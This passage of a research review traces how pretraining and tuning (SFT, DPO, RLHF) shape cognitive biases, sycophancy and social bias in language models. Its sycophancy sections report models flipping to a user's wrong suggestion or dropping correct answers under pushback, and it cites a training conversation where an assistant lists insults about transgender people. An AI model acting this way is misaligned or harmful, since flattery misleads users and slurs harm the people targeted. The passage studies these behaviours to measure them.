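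### Three tests from psychology

The decoy effect is a change of preference caused by adding an option that nobody would sensibly choose. In the first version of a typical item, the model chooses between a phone that costs 130 dollars, with a quality rating of 40, and one that costs 350 dollars, with a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. The second version adds a decoy, such as a phone that costs 440 dollars and has a rating of 50. The decoy is worse than the 350-dollar phone in both price and quality, but it has a better rating than the cheapest phone. People who see the decoy tend to switch to the 350-dollar phone.

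The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure thing. The first version offers a 20% chance of 4,000 dollars or a 25% chance of 3,000. The second offers an 80% chance of 4,000 or a certain 3,000. Many people take the larger prize in the first version and the certain one in the second. Taking the certain prize could be ordinary caution, but switching is inconsistent. Let $u$ be the value that someone places on each prize, with nothing worth zero. Taking the certain prize means that

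$$u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)$$

Dividing both sides by four gives $0.25\,u(3000)>0.2\,u(4000)$, so the same person should also choose the smaller prize in the first version.

Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If every zint is a thade and some thades are snaff, it doesn't follow that some zints are snaff, because the snaff thades might all be something other than zints. Likewise, if every diamond is a gem and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, but people often accept this argument because they know the conclusion is true.

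For each test, Itzhak and colleagues picked one answer as the target, such as the 350-dollar phone, and calculated

$$\text{bias score}=P(\text{target}\mid\text{second version})-P(\text{target}\mid\text{first version})$$

If a model picks the target 90% of the time with the decoy and 70% without it, the score is 0.2. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. The decoy test has two scores, because the decoy can resemble either the cheaper or the more expensive product. The belief bias test also has two, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. For both, the target is the correct answer, and the score is how much more accurate the model is when common knowledge agrees with the logic than when the argument is about made-up things. A model that handles familiar words better would also score higher.

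A model can score near zero without choosing sensibly. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 model, DaVinci, almost always picked the last option. The test used every order of the options, so a model that always picks the last one would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, for a score of −0.17. DaVinci's two decoy scores were −0.15 and −0.17. The certainty test has two options in both versions, so the same habit would give a score of zero, and DaVinci scored 0.00.

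### Base models and their tuned versions

Two of the comparisons isolate instruction tuning because their tuned models, Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, had no RLHF. Flan-T5 is Google's T5 model fine-tuned on a large collection of language tasks written as instructions, and Mistral-Instruct is Mistral 7B fine-tuned on public instruction data.

| Bias score | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
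|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, more expensive target | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Nine of the ten scores rose after tuning, but the increases for Flan-T5 on certainty and Mistral-Instruct on the cheaper decoy target were not statistically significant. The tenth score fell because Flan-T5 already chose the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, and adding one could only reduce that share.

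OpenAI's models became more biased too. The certainty score was 0.24 for text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor to DaVinci, and 0.67 for text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to show that RLHF caused the second increase, but RLHF did not remove the bias.

Instruction tuning alone can therefore raise these scores, but it is less clear that it creates the biases. Itzhak and colleagues scored the base models by the probability they gave each possible answer and the tuned models by what they wrote, which makes the comparison uneven. In another test, they first showed the models a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to make the format clear. With these examples, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without them. For Mistral, tuning may have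 brought out an existing bias that the question alone did not. The other base models' scores stayed low.

Among the three GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias. This is plausible because a model whose answers don't depend on an argument's content can't be biased by how believable the conclusion is.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), by members of the same group, followed up with a controlled experiment, starting from a discrepancy between models. All three scores had risen in T5 after instruction tuning. In OLMo-7B, the certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 and the belief score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32, while the belief score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53. The difference could come from the base models or from their instruction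 data.

To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on both datasets. OLMo's own dataset was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's was Flan, a collection of single tasks. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and the starting values of the trainable weights, for a total of 12 models. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

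The models were tested for 32 biases, most of them from a benchmark of management decisions. In the benchmark's anchoring test, for example, a manager decides what share of some testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. In one version, the model is first asked whether the share should be more than 74%, and a biased model then chooses a higher share than it would without that question.

On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on a general-knowledge test, but some individual biases changed sign. For OLMo trained on Tulu-2, the score for preferring the status quo was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in the three runs. A comparison of one base model with one tuned version, as in *Instructed to Bias*, is therefore less reliable than its significance tests suggest. For example, Flan-T5's belief score for valid arguments was 0.50, but the three new runs of T5 on Flan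 averaged only 0.10. LoRA and the smaller dataset may account for some of the difference.

The table shows what happened to two biases after the swap, averaged over the seeds.

| Base model and bias | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5, belief, valid arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, certainty | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| T5, certainty | 0.07 | 0.12 |

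The belief scores depended mostly on the base model and hardly at all on the instruction data. The certainty scores showed the same tendency, but they varied too much between seeds to be convincing.

To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. They then grouped the models by base model or by instruction dataset and asked which grouping fitted better. One measure of fit is the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group, its score is

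$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, so higher is better. The Davies–Bouldin index measures how much the groups resemble each other, so lower is better.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|
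| At random | 0.014 | 1.07 | 3.29 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 2.75 | 2.04 |

Grouping the models by base model fitted best on every measure, including when each test scenario had a separate score. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral with two instruction datasets gave the same result. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning makes smaller adjustments.

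The experiment shows that the base model mattered more than the choice between these two datasets. But the silhouette score was low (0.104), and models with different base models were only about 12% further apart, on average, than models with the same one. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so pretraining data may not explain all of that gap. Because the clustering compared tuned models only with each other, it shows that the base model influences which biases a model has after tuning, but not that the base model already had those biases.

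### Hints, distractions and invented answers

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven kinds of cues that push a model towards a particular wrong answer. In the simplest, the user suggests the wrong answer, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Two others add an irrelevant argument or a true but irrelevant fact that points to the wrong answer. Three use misleading examples, which either have wrong labels, link one answer letter to questions that end in "squares", or follow a pattern of hindsight bias. The last adds an invented earlier turn in which the assistant gave the wrong answer.

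A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but gives the cue's answer when the cue is present. The table shows how often five base models and their released versions flipped, as a share of the questions on which they either flipped or kept the right answer.

| Model | Base, questions counted | Base, flipped | Released, questions counted | Released, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,173 | 0.3% | 12,686 | 47% |
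| Gemma-2-9B | 3,987 | 1.6% | 16,458 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,437 | 6.6% | 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3,707 | 7.6% | 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,248 | 54% | 15,583 | 24% |

Four of the five base models rarely flipped. Qwen's was the exception, possibly because its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

The released models had various kinds of post-training, but OLMo-2's intermediate checkpoints allow its training stages to be compared. Its flip rate, counted slightly differently, rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, so SFT was enough to make this model easy to sway without preference training or RLHF.

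Gupta and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the models. For each kind of cue, they took a model's average internal activity $\mu_{\text{flip}}$ on prompts where it flipped, and subtracted its average activity $\mu_{\text{resist}}$ on prompts where it kept the right answer:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{flip}}-\mu_{\text{resist}}}{\|\mu_{\text{flip}}-\mu_{\text{resist}}\|}$$

The resulting direction should distinguish giving in from holding firm. Given one prompt of each type from a dataset not used to find the direction, it ranked them correctly 69–82% of the time, depending on the model (chance is 50%). Subtracting the direction from a model's activity restored the right answer on 7–20% of the questions where the model had switched, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

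Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so Gupta and colleagues gave them the same prompts and checked whether their activity distinguished the prompts on which the released version flipped from those on which it resisted. Some of those questions may be harder than others, so they repeated the check without the cue. In the four base models other than Qwen, the cue improved ranking accuracy by only 1–9 percentage points. In the released models, the direction beat chance by 20–31 points. They conclude that alignment tuning amplifies the direction three- to fivefold.

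That multiple is rough because only the base-model figure subtracts the effect of question difficulty. "Amplifies" also understates how much the direction changes between the four base models and their released versions. The similarity between the directions before and after averaged 0.04–0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The base models showed the clearest sign of bias when the user suggested an answer, a cue that added 17 points. The cues for five of the other biases added about 3 points on average.

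### Whether the studies conflict

*Instructed to Bias* and the study by Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, and both attributed bias to tuning. The 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues examined why tuned models differ from one another, and attributed bias to pretraining. All three results can be right, because a bias can first appear during tuning and still take a form that depends on the base model. The studies also cover different biases, and nobody has shown that models that are biased by decoy options also tend to give in to users.

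Other recent work disagrees more directly with Gupta and colleagues. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer, $x$ the suggested one, $p_0$ the probabilities without the suggestion and $p_s$ those with it, then

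$$\text{push}=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}-\log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The first term is the initial lead of the model's own answer. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as this lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, while a tuned model gives them 98% and 1%. The leads are 1.1 and 4.6, so a push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's.

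The real models behaved similarly. Tuning made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. Tuned models also changed their answers less often than base models when the prompt included "I think the answer is B". Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong.

Gupta and colleagues found that the same kind of suggestion almost never flipped the answers of some of the same base models. The most likely reason is the prompt format. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, base models were nearly as accurate as their tuned versions on three of the four datasets. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the four base models other than Qwen had only an eighth to a third as many questions that could be counted as their tuned versions did. A base model that gives the same letter to almost every question will sometimes be right by luck, and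 it will never flip. The low flip rates may therefore partly reflect answers that did not depend on the question, much like DaVinci's choice of the last option.

Yao and colleagues found one behaviour that tuning adds. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer, while every tuned model abandoned it more often than its base model did. Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, did this most often after SFT, and DPO then reduced the rate.

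Which later stage matters most depends on the model and the test. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three open model families. After SFT, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one measure of agreement more than doubled during OLMo 3's DPO stage.

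The most detailed study, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), tested 741 checkpoints from 30 models on moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree. Most of the models already tended to give in before post-training, which then raised or lowered that tendency. But which questions a model gave in on most was largely settled during post-training. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the checkpoint after preference training to predict this pattern removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for answers given without pressure. Using another model tuned from the same base removed only 19%.

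This seems at odds with the finding that bias patterns follow the base model. However, those groupings were weak, and the base models being compared were very different to begin with. The tests also measured different things.

Huang and Cai also found that OLMo 3's tendency to give in more than doubled within 2,000 training steps when instruction data was added in the later part of pretraining. If a base model has already trained on instructions, comparing it with its tuned version can't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning.

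### Whether tuned models simply follow the prompt more

One objection to all these comparisons is that instruction tuning teaches a model to use what is in the prompt, including the misleading parts, so the increase in bias is a side effect of following instructions. Gupta and colleagues reply that only one of their seven cues, the user's suggestion, resembles an instruction. They also compared each bias's own direction with a single direction trained on the other biases together, and the bias's own direction worked better in every case they tested. They accept that tuning may still change how models use context in general.

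The decoy and belief tests support part of their reply, because the model can't infer the expected answer from a worse phone or from the fact that diamonds are transparent. But a broader version of the objection is hard to dismiss. DaVinci avoided the decoy effect because it ignored the phones altogether, and a tuned model that compares them properly can go wrong in more ways. Some of the measured increase in bias probably comes from the model becoming more capable, in which case the base model's lower score is not a good target. Matching models by how firmly they hold their answers, as Yao and colleagues did, is a fairer way to compare them.

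### Biases in newer models

Belief bias has almost disappeared in some newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy on arguments where logic agrees with intuition and arguments where it doesn't. Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% on the first kind and 35.2% on the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100.0% and 99.2%.

Biases in newer models also don't always resemble human ones. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 items from the management benchmark used in the 2025 swapping experiment. Of six biases, only anchoring moved answers in the same direction as it moves people's. Framing, which presents the same facts as a gain or a loss, reliably moved answers the opposite way. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases. Telling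 the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five items that tested it, but five items are too few to establish the effect.

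## How the supervised starting model affects social bias after DPO

DPO starts from an existing model and measures changes against it. That model has usually been through SFT, so it may carry social biases from pretraining, the SFT examples or both. DPO could reduce those biases, leave them unchanged or add to them. One way to find out is to apply DPO with the same preference pairs to models with and without SFT.

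*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 public models in this way for bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. The models are two sizes of Pythia and two of first-generation Llama, each in four versions: base, SFT only, DPO only, and SFT followed by DPO. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training models of this kind on three public preference datasets. The SFT examples were preferred answers from the preference data, not a separate set of instructions.

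### Finishing a sentence about someone's gender

Each test prompt gives a person's name and gender and stops mid-sentence, as in "Alex is genderfluid and". Combining 100 names, 50 identities and 18 phrasings gives 90,000 prompts. Each model completed every prompt five times, writing up to 200 tokens each time. A classifier labeled each completion as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the person. The bias measure is the percentage of negative completions for gender-diverse identities minus the percentage for the four binary ones (girl, woman, boy and man).

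| Gap in negative regard, in percentage points | Base | SFT | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 | 12.53 | 7.98 | 15.51 |
| Llama 7B | 7.02 | 10.16 | 6.84 | 13.59 |
| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 |

Ovalle and colleagues state that DPO alone significantly narrowed the gap in three of the four models, but their 95% confidence intervals support this only for the two Pythia models. For Pythia 6.9B, the interval fell from 10.3–12.6 in the base model to 6.9–8.9 after DPO. For Llama 7B, the interval barely changed. For Llama 13B, the gap clearly widened, with the interval rising from 2.7–5.2 to 8.5–10.5.

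After SFT, DPO did not narrow the gap in any model. It widened the gap by about three points in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. In the other two models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, so SFT accounts for nearly all of the increase in Llama 13B. In Pythia 6.9B, whether DPO widened or narrowed the gap depended on the starting model.

The base models' gaps differed by almost 11 points, but after SFT and DPO all four models had gaps between 13 and 16 points. The shared training data therefore seems to have influenced the final gap more than the base model did, although four models are too few to be sure.

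Ovalle and colleagues suspect that the SFT examples are part of the cause. They searched the preference datasets for words such as "transgender" and found 1,043 examples in Reddit posts, 250 in the HH conversations and 12 in the third dataset. The Reddit examples include arguments about transgender athletes. In one HH conversation, a user keeps asking for insults about transgender people until the assistant lists some. When the preferred answer is poor, DPO still contrasts it with a worse one, whereas SFT shows the model only the preferred answer, so the model learns to reproduce it along with its faults. Ovalle and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing such examples.

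Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO always needed SFT for the best results. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), however, models' agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40% to more than 80% both with DPO and with RLHF using PPO, and SFT caused most of the increase. The paper suggests that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users in general, so this score may partly reflect sycophancy.

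### What counts as negative

Text can have negative regard without being hostile. One prompt introduced a person called Gentle as "an out and proud bigender person". The base version of Llama 13B continued by saying that transitioning was slow but important. After DPO, the model wrote that Gentle was afraid of being fired if the bosses found out. The probability of a negative label rose from 5% to over 90%. Such a story could be sympathetic, and this kind of discrimination does happen. Ovalle and colleagues still consider the change harmful, because the model went from writing ordinary stories about gender-diverse people to writing tragic ones.

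In a sample of texts in which DPO had caused a similarly sharp change, the most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sexual content. The proportions varied widely between models. Social rejection, for example, made up between 4% and 32% of the texts. At every training stage, prompts that said someone "came out as" an identity led to more negative texts than prompts that said the person "is" that identity.

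The classifier may also react to the identity words themselves. A separate toxicity classifier flagged 42.3% of texts about genderfluid people, 7.2% of those about transgender people and 0.1% of those about men. The texts may really have differed this much in toxicity, but a classifier that treats unusual words as a sign of toxicity would give similar results. If the regard classifier makes the same error at every training stage, much of it cancels out when comparing stages, but the absolute size of the gap remains uncertain.

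### Reading bias from DPO's implicit reward

A model trained with DPO also contains an implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$, which Ovalle and colleagues used to look for bias without a classifier. They made 15,600 pairs from stigmatizing sentences in WinoQueer, a test set that LGBTQ+ people helped to write. Both sentences in a pair make the same claim, such as that a group is unfit for professional work, but one is about a gender-diverse group and the other about a binary one. They prompted the model for the more likely sentence and counted the one with the higher implicit reward as its choice. A model without a preference would choose the gender-diverse version half the time.

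| | Gender-diverse version chosen, DPO alone | Gender-diverse version chosen, SFT then DPO | Correlation with reference, DPO alone | Correlation with reference, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.7% | 50.7% | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.6% | 61.0% | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Llama 7B | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Llama 13B | 74.4% | 91.5% | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Seven of the eight models chose the gender-diverse version significantly more than half the time. To see what this means, let $b_\theta$ be the log odds that the trained model gives to the gender-diverse sentence over the binary one, and $b_{\text{ref}}$ the same quantity for its reference model. The difference between the two implicit rewards is

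$$\beta\,(b_\theta-b_{\text{ref}})$$

The measure therefore detects only the bias that DPO added. A model identical to its reference model would have an implicit reward of zero for every sentence, however biased both models were. The measure also counts a tiny shift as much as a large one.

This helps explain why the implicit reward and the generated text can show different patterns of bias. With DPO alone, Pythia 6.9B assigned a higher implicit reward to the gender-diverse version in 72% of pairs, yet its gap in negative regard shrank. The versions with and without SFT also have different reference models, so the increase for Llama 13B from 74.4% to 91.5% does not by itself show that the version with SFT is more biased. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. These probably include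 sentences with rare identity words. Running the same test on neutral or flattering sentences would show whether the preference is specific to stigmatizing ones.

The correlations compare the reference model's leaning, $b_{\text{ref}}$, with the trained model's choice. Judging by the formula, a positive correlation means that DPO tended to push the model further the way its reference model already leaned, and a negative one means that DPO tended to pull it back. If DPO kept the bias in full and made only unrelated changes, $b_\theta-b_{\text{ref}}$ would not depend on $b_{\text{ref}}$, and the correlation would be zero. Ovalle and colleagues instead interpret a positive correlation as a sign that DPO preserved the reference model's bias, and no correlation as a sign that no bias carried over.

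Under this interpretation, DPO slightly strengthened the existing leanings of the Llama models and weakened those of most of the Pythia models. But all the correlations are fairly weak. Even the correlation of 0.21 for Llama 13B corresponds to only about 4% of the variation.

### How a reference model passes on its bias

Even perfectly fair preference labels may not remove a bias from the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show this with the formula for the best model, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. For two answers, it gives

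$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a reference model makes the surgeon a man in 90% of its stories about surgeons. If raters care only about the quality of the story, equally good versions with a man and a woman have the same reward. The exponential is then 1, and the model still makes the surgeon a man 90% of the time after DPO. Lowering β doesn't change this, because the labels contain no gender preference to strengthen.

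The table shows how often the best model makes the surgeon a man if some raters do prefer the version with a woman.

| Raters who prefer the version with a woman | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 55% | 88% | 86% | 55% |
| 60% | 86% | 80% | 14% |
| 70% | 79% | 62% | 0.2% |

A high β keeps the model close to its reference model, so most of the bias remains even when a clear majority of raters object to it. With a low β, a slight majority is enough to correct the bias, and a larger majority produces the opposite bias. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing KL divergence with another measure from the same family doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

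DPO and RLHF share this optimum, so omitting RLHF does not create the problem. In practice, DPO keeps the model close to its reference less reliably than RLHF does on answers outside the dataset, so a bias on subjects the preference pairs don't cover may also change unpredictably.

RLHF can also inherit bias through the reward model, which developers normally build from a language model too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference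 training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference between them narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen. These differences are in values, not in the treatment of social groups, but they show that a separate reward model doesn't give RLHF a neutral starting point.

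### Bias against a dialect and bias against a named race

A model may describe a group favorably when a prompt names it but judge its members harshly when only their way of writing identifies them. Researchers call bias against a named group overt, and bias against a group identified only by its way of writing covert. Sociolinguists measure covert bias in people with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and describe the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique into matched-guise probing for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

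They used tweets in African American English and translations into Standard American English. A prompt presents one version and asks for a word that describes the writer. If $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the prompts with the two versions of tweet $i$, the association score for a trait $t$ over $n$ pairs is

$$q(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid a_i)}{p(t\mid s_i)}$$

A positive score means the model associates the trait with African American English. If "lazy" is always twice as probable after the African American English version, its score is log 2, or 0.69. A variant uses unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is more realistic because people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things. To measure overt bias, the researchers name the person's race instead of quoting a tweet.

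Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in their study with RLHF, associated African Americans with entirely positive traits when the prompt named their race and entirely negative ones when only the dialect indicated it. They also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the traits given when the prompt named race scored 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The traits given when only the dialect indicated race scored −1.15 and −1.03, which is not a significant difference. OpenAI changed more than one thing between these models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

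### DPO, ORPO and RLHF on the same base model

*Aligning to What?* provides a more controlled test. It compares versions of Llama 3 8B trained on the HH preference data with DPO, ORPO and RLOO. Like DPO, ORPO trains on fixed pairs, but it has no reference model. RLOO is a form of RLHF in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of each answer that a reward model scores above the average of the others.

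Base Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. This pattern persisted after all three methods. Each figure in the table is the average score for the least favourable traits minus that for the most favourable, or for the least prestigious jobs minus that for the most prestigious. A positive figure means that the model associates the worse traits or jobs more strongly than the better ones with African American English, or with African Americans when the prompt names a race.

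| Model | Traits, dialect only | Traits, race named | Jobs, dialect only | Jobs, race named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| ORPO | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| RLOO | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.54 |

DPO made the covert bias noticeably worse, especially for jobs. ORPO reversed the overt bias in traits, while the covert bias grew. For prestigious jobs, Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's assistant version, is strongly biased towards African Americans when the prompt names their race, but biased against people who write in African American English. A developer who tested only with named races could easily conclude that the model had no bias against African Americans in employment.

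RLOO changed the covert bias least, but this is weak evidence that RLHF protects against it. Its learning rate was a sixteenth of DPO's and its batches were twelve times larger, so the model may have learned less. One reward model scored its answers slightly higher than the base model's, and another scored them lower. The figures also come from single training runs, and the overt scores are especially noisy because they depend on a few words for race.

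The covert pattern remained after training with ORPO, which has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that penalty can't be the only reason why bias persists. The bias is already in the weights that training starts from, and ordinary preference pairs provide little training signal to change it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach equal treatment of the two dialects.

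### Whether SFT makes associations harder to change

*Aligning to What?* also fine-tuned Llama 3 on 100,000 general instructions before applying DPO. The table shows the average change in association scores ± standard deviation.

| Associations | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, dialect, same meaning | 0.175 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.005 |
| Traits, dialect, unrelated tweets | −0.026 ± 0.201 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
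| Traits, race named | −0.365 ± 0.232 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Jobs, dialect, same meaning | −0.022 ± 0.074 | 0.077 ± 0.009 |
| Jobs, dialect, unrelated tweets | −0.239 ± 0.309 | 0.081 ± 0.013 |
| Jobs, race named | 0.190 ± 0.796 | −0.025 ± 0.019 |

With SFT first, the changes varied much less in all six rows, and the average change was smaller in four of them. The researchers conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. However, the two runs also used different optimizers, the algorithms that use the loss to update the weights, and the run with SFT used batches twice as large. Larger batches result in fewer updates per pass over the data, which could also limit how much the associations change.

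Another run without SFT allows a partial check because it used the same optimizer and learning rate as the run with SFT. Its batches were half as large, like those of the original run without SFT, and half of its preference data was in African American English. Its scores changed by 0.106 ± 0.020 for traits with tweets of the same meaning and by −0.091 ± 0.019 with race named. Both changes are between the two corresponding results in the table. SFT may still make associations harder to change, but probably by less than the original comparison suggests, and the difference in batch size could explain part of the remaining effect.

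This effect would fit the large changes Ovalle and colleagues found after SFT. They examined models fine-tuned on preferred answers that included arguments and insults about gender-diverse people, whereas the Llama 3 experiment used general instructions. SFT can introduce bias from its examples and may also make existing associations harder for DPO to change. In the Llama 3 experiment, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might have changed the associations more.

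### Newer models

Both DPO studies used English text and fairly small models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the Pythia and first-generation Llama models are several years old. More recent tests show that dialect still affects how models judge a text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models, including Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, labelled the sentiment of posts in African American English and of their translations into Standard American English. To allow for translation errors, the researchers translated the standard versions back and kept only posts whose label stayed the same after this back-translation. Depending on the model, 13–48% of the remaining posts still had a different label in Standard American English.

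In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rating the writers of equivalent tweets in different dialects showed stronger bias when they saw both versions together than when they saw them separately. Preference labelling normally compares two answers, so an AI judge could add dialect bias to the pairs when the answers differ in dialect. Reward models may also add dialect bias, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues in which they were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English.

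These newer studies don't separate the effects of SFT and DPO, which requires checkpoints from each stage, such as those available for OLMo.

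## At which training stage social bias appears

Three studies from 2026 used OLMo's public checkpoints to trace social bias through training, and their findings seem to conflict. In one, stereotypes formed early in pretraining and later stages hardly changed them. In another, the model wrote about far more women after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the third, SFT doubled the model's bias against older job applicants.

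### Stereotypes in pairs of sentences

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints from several open model families on two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both use pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The researchers calculated the log probability the model gave each sentence, divided it by the sentence's length, and counted how often the stereotypical sentence had the higher value. A score of 50% should mean that the model favours neither side.

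Their most detailed results are for OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters. They conclude that it acquired its bias in the first 130,000 of about 1.9 million training steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 43.4% after 300 steps to 54.9% after 10,000 and 58.1% after 130,000, then rose slowly to 59.7% by the end. About 70% of the total increase came in the first 0.5% of pretraining.

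Yahia and colleagues suspect that the model learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns language, from which words appear near each other. To check, they measured these associations in samples of the pretraining data. For a word $u$ that names a group and a word $v$ that describes it, the pointwise mutual information is

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

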